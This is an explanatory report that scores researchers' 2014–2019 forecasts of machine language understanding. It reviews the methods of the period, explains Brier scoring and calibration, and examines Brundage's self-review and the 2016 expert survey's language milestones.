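# How well AI researchers of 2014 to 2019 forecast progress in language understanding

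## Language understanding as a research problem in 2014 to 2019

Language understanding, in artificial intelligence, is the ability to use text as a competent reader does. Between 2014 and 2019, many AI researchers predicted in surveys, interviews, essays and panel discussions when machines would achieve it. In 2014, the best systems produced rough translations and answered narrow kinds of questions. By the end of 2019, researchers had published the main methods behind today's language models, which are programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions and write. Judging a forecast fairly means considering what the forecaster could have known at the time.

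### Three abilities

Reading comprehension is the ability to answer questions about a given passage. In an example from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a system receives a paragraph about weather and the question "what causes precipitation to fall?" It has to find the phrase "falls under gravity", work out that "under" marks a cause here, not a place, and return the word "gravity". The system needs no facts from outside the paragraph, but designers of such tests had trouble preventing systems from using them. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues made questions by blanking out names in news summaries. They noticed that a program could complete "Could Saccharin help beat X?" with "cancer" from word statistics, without looking at the article. So they replaced every name with an arbitrary marker and reshuffled the markers each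 time, which left the article as the only source of the answer.

In open-domain question answering, the system is given a question without a passage that contains the answer. To answer "What part of the atom did Chadwick discover?", it must either find the answer (the neutron) or already have it stored. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) had their system search more than five million Wikipedia articles and retrieve five for each question. For questions from Rajpurkar and colleagues' collection, those five articles contained the answer 77.8% of the time, so even a perfect reading component would have missed more than a fifth of the answers.

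Common sense is the ability to use everyday knowledge that hardly anyone writes down. In their 2015 review, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus ask whether the carrot or the pin ends up with a hole when someone sticks a pin into a carrot. They also discuss the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve easily. In "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the council. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't settle either version, so the reader has to know how councils and demonstrators tend to behave.

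Reading and common sense overlap less than one might expect. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of their questions by hand, only 9.1% needed world knowledge to connect the wording of the question with that of the passage, and 13.6% required combining several sentences. A system could do well on such questions with very little common sense, so forecasts about reading and common sense need to be scored separately.

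### What systems could do in 2014

*Advances in natural language processing*, a review by Hirschberg and Manning published in *Science* in July 2015, describes the state of the field at the time. Free online translation was good enough to get the gist of a page. Spoken assistants worked fairly well if the designers knew the topic in advance and could guess the likely words, but not very well if users could talk about anything. Programs could pull simple facts out of text, such as who was whose child, particularly in specialised fields like biomedicine. Many programs for sorting documents still looked only at which words a document contained and ignored their order.

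Even Google Translate depended on shallow cues about which words tend to occur near each other. In June 2015, Davis and Marcus gave it the sentence "The electrician is working", and it correctly used the German verb for labouring. When they put a few words between "electrician" and "working", it used the verb for a machine that functions properly, because the two words were no longer close together.

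IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but according to Davis and Marcus, commonsense reasoning contributed little. They said Watson worked mostly by matching words and phrases in the question to snippets of web documents, using a large set of highly tuned rules. In MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015), Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, called Watson "cute as a demonstration" and doubted that the work would carry over to anything else.

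Researchers had barely begun to build programs that learned to read from examples. Hermann and colleagues point out that before 2015, collections of passages with questions and answers contained only hundreds of examples, enough to test a system but not to train one. Facebook's researchers had built a neural network with a separate store for facts. It could answer "Where was Frodo before Mount Doom?" from a very simplified summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, after training on equally simple texts in which characters walk from room to room.

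Researchers had made less progress on common sense. The CYC project had been entering everyday knowledge by hand since 1984, and its 2012 public version held about two million facts, mostly of the kind "a dog is a mammal". By June 2015, NELL, a program that gathered facts from the web automatically, had collected 9,047 instances of "amphibian" and none of "poem".

### Why language looked harder than images or speech

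Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had by then transformed two neighbouring fields. *Representation Learning* (2012) reports that the best error rate on ImageNet, the standard test of recognising objects in photographs, fell from 26.1% to 15.3% in one step, a cut of about two fifths. The same review reports that a newer kind of neural network reduced perplexity, a measure used for language, from 140 to 102. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a program is choosing between when it predicts the next one. This 27% drop is on a quite different scale from the ImageNet result, and it did not make machines noticeably better at answering questions.

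Christopher Manning, a leading language researcher at Stanford, thought the contrast might last. In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015), he observed that error rates on higher-level language tasks had not suddenly fallen by 25% or 50%, and suggested that gains on that scale might only be possible in "true signal processing tasks", where a system turns sound or pixels into labels. He still expected deep models to be useful for language. LeCun was more confident, arguing that deep learning had improved accuracy wherever anyone had applied it.

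The doubters based their case on arguments as well as a track record. Marcus told MIT Technology Review that image recognition could rely on large volumes of carefully annotated examples, but that there might never be enough for language. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that conversation needed logic and planning, which were very different from sorting pixels or sounds into categories.

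Davis and Marcus added an argument from rare cases. Anyone can understand "moldy blueberry soda", but a Google search in June 2015 found no instance of the phrase, and language is full of such combinations. They argued that a system that learns the frequent cases improves quickly to a mediocre level and then slows down, because each remaining error belongs to a different rare case. Everyday knowledge also includes many rare cases. For example, a robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, but few texts will ever mention this.

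This is a serious argument, but its weak point is easier to see now. It shows that a system cannot simply look up each fact, but it leaves open the possibility that a system could learn something more general from which the fact follows. Davis and Marcus saw that possibility, and expected it to require an explicit description of the underlying knowledge and a powerful program to reason over it. Nobody in 2014 had tested, at the scale that later mattered, whether a network could learn enough of that knowledge just by predicting text.

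### From word vectors to large pretrained models

The first step was the word vector, a list of numbers that stands for a word. A program goes through a large body of text and adjusts the numbers until each word's list helps to predict the words around it. Words used in similar ways end up with similar lists. In the best-known example, from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "Queen". The weakness is that each word has only one vector whatever the context, so "star" has the same vector whether it means an object in the sky or a film actor.

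Recurrent networks handled context by reading a sentence one word at a time and updating a running summary, stored as a list of numbers, after each word. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), one such network compressed an English sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and a second network produced the French translation from it. The translations were good, even for long sentences, but they improved markedly when the researchers reversed the English word order, which put the opening words of the English next to those of the French. Distance between related words evidently still made learning harder.

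Attention, which researchers on translation introduced in 2014, removed the need to squeeze everything into one summary. Hermann and colleagues applied it to reading. Their network keeps a vector yₜ for every word t of the document and computes a score eₜ for how much that word matters to the question. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

wₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ),

and passes on the weighted sum Σₜ wₜyₜ. If three words score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first word dominates and the others still count a little. The network learns the scoring from examples.

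In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network that keeps attention but drops word-by-word reading. In each layer, every word draws directly on every other word, so a word's vector depends on its sentence, and the distance between words matters much less. The network can also process a whole passage in parallel, which made it practical to train on far more text.

The step taken in 2018 was pretraining, which means training a model on a large body of general text before applying it to a particular task. Word vectors were already a limited form of this. The 2017 system of Chen and colleagues used vectors derived from 840 billion words of web text, but it had to learn everything else, including how words combine into an answer, from sets of questions, the main one containing about 87,600. The 2018 systems pretrained the whole network instead of just the bottom layer. OpenAI's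 GPT-1, released in June 2018, first learned to predict the next word in ordinary text and then trained briefly on each task. Google's BERT followed that autumn. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, reports that by 2019 pretrained systems had halved the error rate on reading questions that other researchers had altered to fool machines.

Language models grew from 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in GPT-1 to 1.5 billion in GPT-2 in 2019 and 175 billion in GPT-3 in 2020. The largest models could attempt a new task from an instruction or a few examples, with no further training.

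Forecasters in 2014 and 2015 and respondents to the main 2016 survey therefore knew word vectors and recurrent networks and could have read about attention. The transformer did not exist yet. A few groups had tried pretraining more than the word vectors, but this was not yet the standard method, and specialists were slow to see how soon it would be. *A Survey of the Usages of Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2018) places the major role of pretraining "further forward", though GPT-1 and BERT came out that same year. Forecasters in 2019 knew every method on the list, and the only thing they had not yet seen was the effect of another hundredfold increase in size.

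Hirschberg and Manning wrote in 2015 that the truly difficult problems would "probably require new discoveries in linguistics and inference". How wrong they were is debatable. *The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that networks can learn from data much of what linguists had assumed to be innate, which is evidence against the prediction. But it also argues that the nature of language shaped the new architectures, which slightly supports the prediction.

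### Surveys and public statements

Surveys are one of two kinds of surviving evidence about what researchers expected. The 2016 survey asked researchers to estimate when AI would be able to do 32 described tasks. Because a survey collects numerical answers to the same questions from many people, including those no journalist would have interviewed, it can show the median forecast and how widely forecasts varied. It reveals little about why respondents chose particular years. The several hundred answers are also not fully independent, because the respondents read the same papers and go to the same conferences.

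Public statements by named researchers include their reasons, and anyone can look up the researchers' working histories, so these statements are better material for asking whether building systems by hand affects a forecast. Many are hard to score. Manning quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, who said in November 2014 that he would be disappointed if within five years no system could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened. That statement is easier to score than LeCun's remark of June 2015 that language understanding was the "next big step" for deep learning, which gave no deadline and nothing specific to check. The speakers also had interests in what they said. LeCun was recruiting for a laboratory, Marcus had just started an AI company, and Manning's essay grew out of a presidential address telling fellow computational linguists not to panic.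 These interests don't make the statements false, but they do mean that the quotable statements are not a random sample of expert belief.

Pessimistic statements also need to be checked for the age of the systems they are based on. Bowman found researchers citing failures of 2017 systems as if they applied to the pretrained models that came later. He also took a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models at a 2021 conference, and none examined a model newer than summer 2019. The sample is small, but a claim about what "current" systems cannot do may be based on systems that were already years old when it was published.

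### Language models in December 2026

Language models now routinely read passages, answer questions without a passage, and handle everyday situations. Much of the engineering has moved on to long collections of documents in which the answer may be in a chart or a table. *Locate, Judge, Read* (October 2026) describes a system in which one language-model agent gathers evidence and another reads it. The reading agent can open the text around a search result or ask a model that handles images about a single figure. Chen and colleagues also separated finding from reading in 2017, but a language model now chooses what to open next. In an earlier version, the reading agent could also search, and it went back to searching on 66 of 76 calls, so the designers removed its search tool.

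## How to score an old prediction

Using remarks like Hinton's and LeCun's as evidence takes five steps: find the original wording and date, decide whether the remark is a forecast or a comment about difficulty, define the predicted event and its deadline, judge whether the prediction came true, and then calculate a score.

### From a quotation to a ruling

The first step is to check the original wording, because famous predictions change as people repeat them. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, read the passage in context and found that Simon went on to say people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as face-to-face service and work in rough surroundings. Simon's technical claim was still bold, but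 he wasn't forecasting the end of human work. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article got at least one basic fact wrong, calling Alan Turing "Ronald", so a scorer who trusted the magazine might blame Minsky for a forecast he never made.

A remark about a problem's difficulty is not a forecast, because it doesn't include a date. "Common sense is the hardest problem in AI" only ranks problems, and Hirschberg and Manning's expectation that the hard problems would need new discoveries was a claim about method. Such remarks may hint that the speaker expected a long wait, but a reader who adds a number of years is making the forecast for the speaker.

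The scorer next identifies the event and the deadline. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples of good and bad wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and whether it came true depends on how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. The scorer should choose that threshold before looking at the outcome, because otherwise their opinion of the forecaster will tend to influence the choice.

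Even when a prediction is worded precisely, it can be unclear whether it came true. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers who checked this decades later found two sources, but neither had figures for exactly that year.

### Three classes of prediction

Only **dated and checkable** predictions can be scored directly. An invented example is "There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2020 a program will beat the average adult on this reading test." A single result proves little, since events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. If the speaker gave no probability, a scorer can count hits and misses but cannot tell whether the speaker was overconfident. Muehlhauser points out that being right half the time is a poor record for someone who claimed 90% confidence but a fine one for someone who claimed 50%.

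Some predictions have a deadline but are vague about the event. For example, people can disagree about whether "Within ten years, computers will understand what they read" has come true. If every reasonable reading gives the same result, the scorer can still mark the prediction right or wrong. If not, the fair conclusion is that the speaker was right on one reading and wrong on another.

An undated claim that something is far off, such as "Real common sense is still a very long way away," doesn't belong in a numerical score because it has no deadline to miss. It does show how the speaker saw the field at the time, and anyone can measure how long the ability then took to arrive. If it took four years, the speaker was probably too pessimistic, but the claim is too vague to show by how much.

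### The Brier score and its baselines

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities given and the outcomes:

BS = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a researcher gave three events chances of 80%, 60% and 10%, and only the first happened. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. They add up to 0.41, most of it from the 60% forecast, so the score is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14.

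Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a scoring rule that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and his score achieves this. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and announces a probability f, the expected score is 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f², where lower is better. The expected score is lowest, at 0.21, when f is 0.7. It rises to 0.25 if the forecaster announces 50% and to 0.30 if they announce 100%.

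A score means little unless it is compared with what a forecaster with no particular insight would have got. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, because the forecast is 0.5 away from either outcome and that gap is squared. One who picks probabilities at random does worse, averaging 0.33.

The other baseline is the base-rate score. If a share p of the events happened, a forecaster who gave every event the probability p would score

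p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

In the three-forecast example p is 1/3, so the base-rate score is 0.22, and the researcher's 0.14 beats both baselines. The base-rate baseline is slightly harsh, because nobody knows p in advance. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) used ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the occasions. On today's scale, which halves Brier's original scores, the forecaster scored about 0.10 against a base-rate score of 0.21. Someone who had guessed a base rate of 20% instead of 30% would have scored 0.22, so hindsight improved the baseline by only about 0.01.

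The same Brier score can be good on one set of questions and bad on another, so it should be compared with a baseline. A score of 0.10 is excellent if half the events happen, but about twice as bad as the base-rate score of 0.0475 if one in twenty happens. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the others scores about 0.125. Another who has no special insight into the rare events but improves moderately on the even-chance questions, from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and looks better. Two people's Brier scores are therefore safe to compare only when both answered the same questions.

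### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. To check it, a scorer groups the forecasts by probability and counts how many events in each group happened. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a probability of about 70% will have happened.

Thirty forecasts split into five groups leave only six in each. If six independent events each have a 70% chance, three or fewer will happen about a quarter of the time, making a perfectly calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Even larger collections can have some groups that are too small. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested language models on several hundred questions, but one model gave a probability between 50% and 60% only three times. All three events happened, which produced a meaningless spike in its calibration curve.

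Linked questions make this worse. Paleka and colleagues give the example of political questions about 2025 that all depended on who won the 2024 US election. Forecasts about language made in 2016 are linked in a similar, hidden way, because answering questions, writing essays and summarising text all became much easier once pretraining worked. By a standard formula, if every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then N questions estimate an average only as precisely as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent questions would. With 30 questions and a modest correlation of 0.2, that is 30 / 6.8, or about 4.4 independent questions.

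In 2023, staff of the forecasting platform Metaculus analyzed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, on which their community had a Brier score of 0.207. When they simulated outcomes as if the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So the data could neither rule out nor establish perfect calibration. The simulation treated the questions as independent, so the real uncertainty was probably larger.

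A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Paleka and colleagues describe 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else is worse calibrated but far more informative. It also has a slightly better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

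### Biased samples and disputed rulings

A list of famous mistakes, whether optimistic or sceptical, can't show how often researchers were wrong, because the predictions people remember are not a fair sample. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that forecasts of early human-level AI reach the public more often than forecasts of late arrival, partly because people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. It estimates that this shifts the median forecast by less than a decade. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one much-used collection of 65 came from just three groups, and suspected that the collectors had included many of them because they were easy to find. Sceptical predictions can also be overrepresented, since the success of language models gave people a reason to repeat the ones that had turned out most wrong.

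A prediction that machines will "understand" language can be scored by a lenient or a strict standard. By the lenient standard, a machine understands text if it answers questions about it as accurately as ordinary people do on a reasonable test. By the strict standard, it must also be as dependable as a competent reader on unfamiliar texts, including ones altered to trip it up. A system can meet the first standard and fail the second, as the 2017 reading systems did when researchers added distracting sentences to the passages and left the questions unchanged. Some people use "understands" to mean conscious experience, and predictions in that sense can't be scored because no reading test can settle whether a machine has it.

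Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when tasks would be feasible, meaning that a leading lab could build a system to do them in under a year if it chose to. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task may be feasible without one, since perhaps no lab has tried it. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, counted only public achievements and warned that his count was probably too low.

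If a forecast can defensibly be scored in two ways, this report gives both results. The cut-off for evidence is December 2026. A forecast for 2019 still has to come true by 2019, but evidence published up to the cut-off can help decide whether it did. Forecasts with deadlines after the cut-off are not scored unless they also imply a probability for the cut-off date. Including them all would bias the results toward success, because a forecast that something will happen by 2030 can already have come true but cannot yet have failed.

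### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage publicly applied this procedure to his own predictions. He had earlier searched all his tweets for words such as "predict" and "expect", and found far more forecasts than he remembered making. In one from March 2016, he predicted "impressive" but limited dialogue systems from Google, IBM and Facebook in a "few years". He judged this forecast probably too vague to score. So in January 2017 he put his new forecasts in one post, with a confidence level for each, and a year later he scored eleven of them.

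| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Brundage's ruling | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score is 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score is 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score is 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| Superhuman play at *Montezuma's Revenge* | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Superhuman play in the Labyrinth game environment | 60% | True | 0.16 |
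| Impressive transfer learning (reusing skills on new tasks) | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human defeats the Go program AlphaGo | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| Deep learning in a top-three StarCraft bot | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| Much more efficient Atari learning | 70% | True | 0.09 |

He reported a Brier score of 0.22, but his published sum has twelve terms and seems to include a side forecast about transfer learning that he had said he would leave out. The eleven rulings alone give 0.21. Seven of the eleven events happened, so forecasting that base rate for every event would have scored 0.23, slightly worse than he did.

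Several of Brundage's rulings could have gone the other way. The best median Atari score, 434%, came from a system that used far more computing power than earlier ones. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist whom Brundage consulted, thought all three forecasts of Atari scores had failed if systems were compared at equal computing power. Brundage had set no such condition and ruled them true. He was stricter about StarCraft, where the fourth-placed bot used deep learning and the top three apparently didn't. He ruled that forecast false, although his heading had mentioned only "progress". For transfer learning, one of his tests was whether seven out of ten experts would call some result really impressive, but he relied mainly on one expert, who suggested calling the forecast a failure.

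Two of Brundage's forecasts concerned language. One predicted no human-level AI and specified that "fluent all-purpose natural language" would still be missing. He ruled it true and called it a freebie. The other, on speech recognition, was harder to score. In January 2017 he had defined success as better-than-human results on most recognised benchmarks, say seven out of ten that experts would name. A year later he ruled the forecast false because the systems still failed with noisy rooms, strong accents and several people talking at once. He did not ask experts for the list of benchmarks. He judged the forecast on the strict reading, although his original definition was close to the lenient one.

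His score depends heavily on how the ambiguous forecasts are judged. If the three Atari forecasts are judged false, his score rises to 0.30, clearly worse than always saying 50%. If the speech recognition forecast is judged true instead, his score falls to 0.19. But then eight of the eleven events happened, so the base-rate score also falls, to 0.20, and his advantage shrinks. Eleven forecasts with outcomes this open to dispute can't show whether he had skill.

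Brundage thought he did best in areas he knew well, such as Atari, and where he could extend a numerical trend. He did worst where he had trusted a few optimistic experts, as with speech recognition and *Montezuma's Revenge*, or had judged a field by how fashionable it was, as with transfer learning. The pattern is plausible but rests on four misses, and *Montezuma's Revenge* is itself an Atari game. All four misses overestimated progress. He noted that this was partly because several forecasts set a minimum and no maximum, so faster progress than he expected could not count against him.

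## Scoring the language questions of the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey is a broader test than Brundage's forecasts, which were one person's estimates, mostly about games. In the survey, several hundred researchers estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible. Nine of the milestones concern answering questions, translating, writing prose or talking to bank customers. These nine exclude transcribing speech and reading aloud, which are mainly about sound, and explaining a program's moves in a game.

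### How the survey worked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey's main results. Grace and colleagues emailed 1,634 researchers who had presented papers in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded between May 3 and June 28, 2016. The invitation didn't mention the survey's subject, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to reply. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a random sample of those who didn't reply. Grace and colleagues consider this difference small and found that seniority did not predict when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence.

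The respondents were machine learning researchers in general, not language specialists. Each saw four randomly chosen milestones, so a computer vision researcher could easily have had to predict when AI would be able to write a history essay. Between 24 and 52 people answered each question.

Even those numbers overstate how many people answered the same question, because the organisers used two versions. About half the respondents got the fixed-probabilities version, which asks in how many years a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others got the fixed-years version, which asks how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. (Grace and colleagues give the middle date as 25 years, but AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, has 20 in the questions about occupations, and the published answers about milestones also use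 20.)

The two versions of each question measure the same beliefs but often produced different answers. In the detailed results of AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked for a date gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 40 years, while people asked for a probability gave it only 30%. The pattern was weaker across the ten milestones that Levermore (2023) compared. Asking for probabilities at fixed years produced later forecasts for five, earlier forecasts for two and the same forecasts for three.

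Grace and colleagues had no good reason to prefer either version, so they combined them. They first turned each person's three answers into a smooth curve that gives a probability for every future date. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve is

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx.

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k controls the curve's shape, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 1. For each respondent, they chose the k and θ that minimised the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. They then averaged the curves of all n people who had answered about that milestone:

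F̄(t) = (1/n) Σⱼ Fⱼ(t).

The published "median" is the time at which this average curve reaches 50%, which can differ from the median respondent's own date. Suppose three people give a milestone chances of 80%, 50% and 5% within seven years. The median respondent's date is seven years, but the average probability by then is 45%, so the published median would be later. The method also assumes that everyone expects the milestone eventually, because a gamma curve always approaches 100%.

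### What respondents expected

The table shows the published medians, counted from mid-2016, and the median answers to the fixed-probabilities version, which Levermore later scored.

| Milestone | Answers | Published median (years) | Date | Years to 10% / 50% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions, using the web | 46 | 7.2 | 2023 | 3 / 5 / 10 |
| Open-ended factual questions, using the web | 38 | 9.8 | 2026 | 5 / 10 / 15 |
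| Questions without definite answers | 47 | 10 | 2026 | 4 / 10 / 17.5 |
| Translation at amateur level | 42 | 8 | 2024 | 3 / 7 / 15 |
| Telephone banking | 31 | 8.2 | 2024 | 3 / 6 / 10 |
| High-school history essay | 42 | 9.6 | 2026 | 2 / 7 / 15 |
| Bestselling fiction | 27 | 33 | 2049 | 10 / 30 / 50 |
| Translating a newly discovered language from one parallel text | 35 | 16.6 | 2033 | 10 / 20 / 50 |
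| Translating speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films | 38 | 10 | 2026 | 5 / 10 / 15 |

Respondents treated language as several separate problems. They expected machines to be able to look up facts within a few years, but to take a generation to write bestselling fiction.

The essay forecast is the most likely to cause confusion, because people quote it with two different dates. In the fixed-probabilities version, the median respondent gave a 50% chance at seven years, which is 2023. Grace and colleagues wrote "by 2026" in their abstract because the average of all respondents' curves reaches 50% at 9.6 years. Respondents who got the fixed-years version pulled that average later. Their median answers were a 25% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty, which is 2036.

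All three dates accurately reflect the survey, but they lead to different verdicts. If OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first system to meet the milestone, the 2023 forecast was almost exactly right, the 2026 forecast was about three years too late, and the 2036 forecast was more than a decade too late. Anyone who quotes one of these dates as "what experts expected" should say which version it comes from.

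### Which milestones machines had reached by December 2026

The two web-question milestones cover only "easily Googleable" questions. One is for factoid questions, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain, and the other is for open-ended questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave. The machine has to find the answer online and do better than an expert on the topic who also has internet access. Levermore judged both milestones met in February 2023, which was generous for the systems of the time. By December 2026, language models routinely searched the web, opened the sources and wrote an answer, so both are met on the lenient reading.

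The strict reading is harder to satisfy, partly because of the question's wording. An expert with a search engine will get nearly every easily Googleable question right, so a machine has little room to do better. The wording also covers "any" such question, and language models still sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. Proving that a model meets the strict reading would take a large head-to-head test against experts in many fields, so the strict ruling here is "not shown".

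The task of answering questions without definite answers, such as "What causes the demographic transition?" and "Is the thylacine extinct?", is easier to score because the machine only needs to give good answers, without having to outperform anyone. Current models do this on either reading.

**Translation.** The milestone requires translation about as good as that of someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. It covers most kinds of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

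Most published tests are harder for machines to pass, because they compare machines with translations commissioned as a reference standard. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews three years of expert error counts from WMT, the main annual machine translation competition. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference ranked first for five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best machine system beat the human reference for all three pairs that had such counts. For one of these, English to German, the two human references ranked sixth and ninth out of 19.

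A year later, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported a broader test in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They chose harder source texts wherever they had enough material, and had professional annotators rate translations for 15 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group for only six pairs. The test included translation from English into Czech, Chinese and Egyptian Arabic, so it covered the languages the survey had singled out as difficult.

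Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of human reference passages, depending on the language pair, so a machine that beats the reference doesn't always beat a good translator. But the survey asked only about an unskilled bilingual. On the lenient reading, machines had reached this milestone by 2025 and may well have reached it by 2023, so the published median of 2024 was a good forecast.

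Machines still fail on some sentences that an ordinary bilingual would translate correctly. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases, including "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Three leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech as a word for female nurses, although holding a men's record implies that they are men. Each example comes with rules describing the mistakes to look for. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules on about 42% of the examples in the main test set, while the human translations satisfied them almost every time.

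Much of that large gap comes from how the examples were selected. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed it and their own translation passed. When other bilingual annotators scored a sample of these hard cases without seeing the rules, they gave the human translations 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77. After reading the rules, they gave them 91 and 68. Zouhar and colleagues say that their examples may not represent typical text. The benchmark is therefore evidence against the strict reading, which requires systems to handle awkward sentences as dependably as a competent person, but it hardly affects the lenient one.

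The history essay milestone requires AI to write an essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors. The survey's example question is how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI had not met this milestone, and readers challenged him. He replied by citing a teacher who had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or less. One commenter had ChatGPT write the whaling essay and sent it to a friend who teaches history. The friend gave it 5 out of 9, which is a strong pass for a British pupil of 14 to 16 but not a high mark.

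After GPT-4 came out, Levermore wrote that he thought it met the criteria, though he hadn't looked closely and didn't change his published ruling. Models have improved greatly since then, and the lenient ruling for December 2026 is "met". The remaining doubt is about what counts as a plagiarism detector. In 2016 plagiarism detectors looked for copied text, and a newly written essay easily passes that check. Schools now also use software meant to recognise machine-written prose. If that counts as plagiarism detection, whether an essay passes depends on the software and on how the student prompts the model, so the strict ruling is "not shown".

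**Telephone banking.** The machine has to deal with callers as well as human operators do, including unusual requests, without annoying customers more. Levermore ruled this unmet in 2023. Models now seem to have the necessary skills, since they can hold a spoken conversation, follow a bank's procedures and operate its software, and the survey asked only whether a leading lab could build the system within a year. But the claim that they could do the whole job is inferred from general ability, and testing the condition about annoyance requires a comparison with real callers. The scores below therefore include two results for the lenient reading, one with this milestone met and one with it unmet. The strict reading counts it as not shown.

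A machine meets the fiction milestone if it can write a novel or short story good enough to reach the *New York Times* bestseller list. This is an awkward test, because the list measures sales, which also depend on publicity and the author's name. No openly machine-written book has made the list, so the milestone counts as unmet on both readings. The forecast gave it an even chance of being met by 2049, so the forecast has hardly been tested.

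The two milestones on translating new languages also stay unmet, as in Levermore's scoring, but these are the least certain of the "unmet" rulings. A leading lab might well be able to build a system that meets them in a year, but few labs have a reason to try, and a public demonstration would need a language absent from the model's training data.

### Levermore's score for all 32 milestones

Levermore scored the median answers to the fixed-probabilities version in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He reasoned that if a lab had publicly achieved something by then, it had been feasible about a year earlier, because the definition of "feasible" allowed up to a year for building. So he evaluated each forecast at 5.5 years after the survey.

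The survey gives dates for only three probabilities per milestone, so he rounded each forecast to the highest probability whose date had passed, or to 10% if none had. For essays, the 10% date was two years after the survey and the 50% date was seven years after, so at 5.5 years he counted the forecast as 10%.

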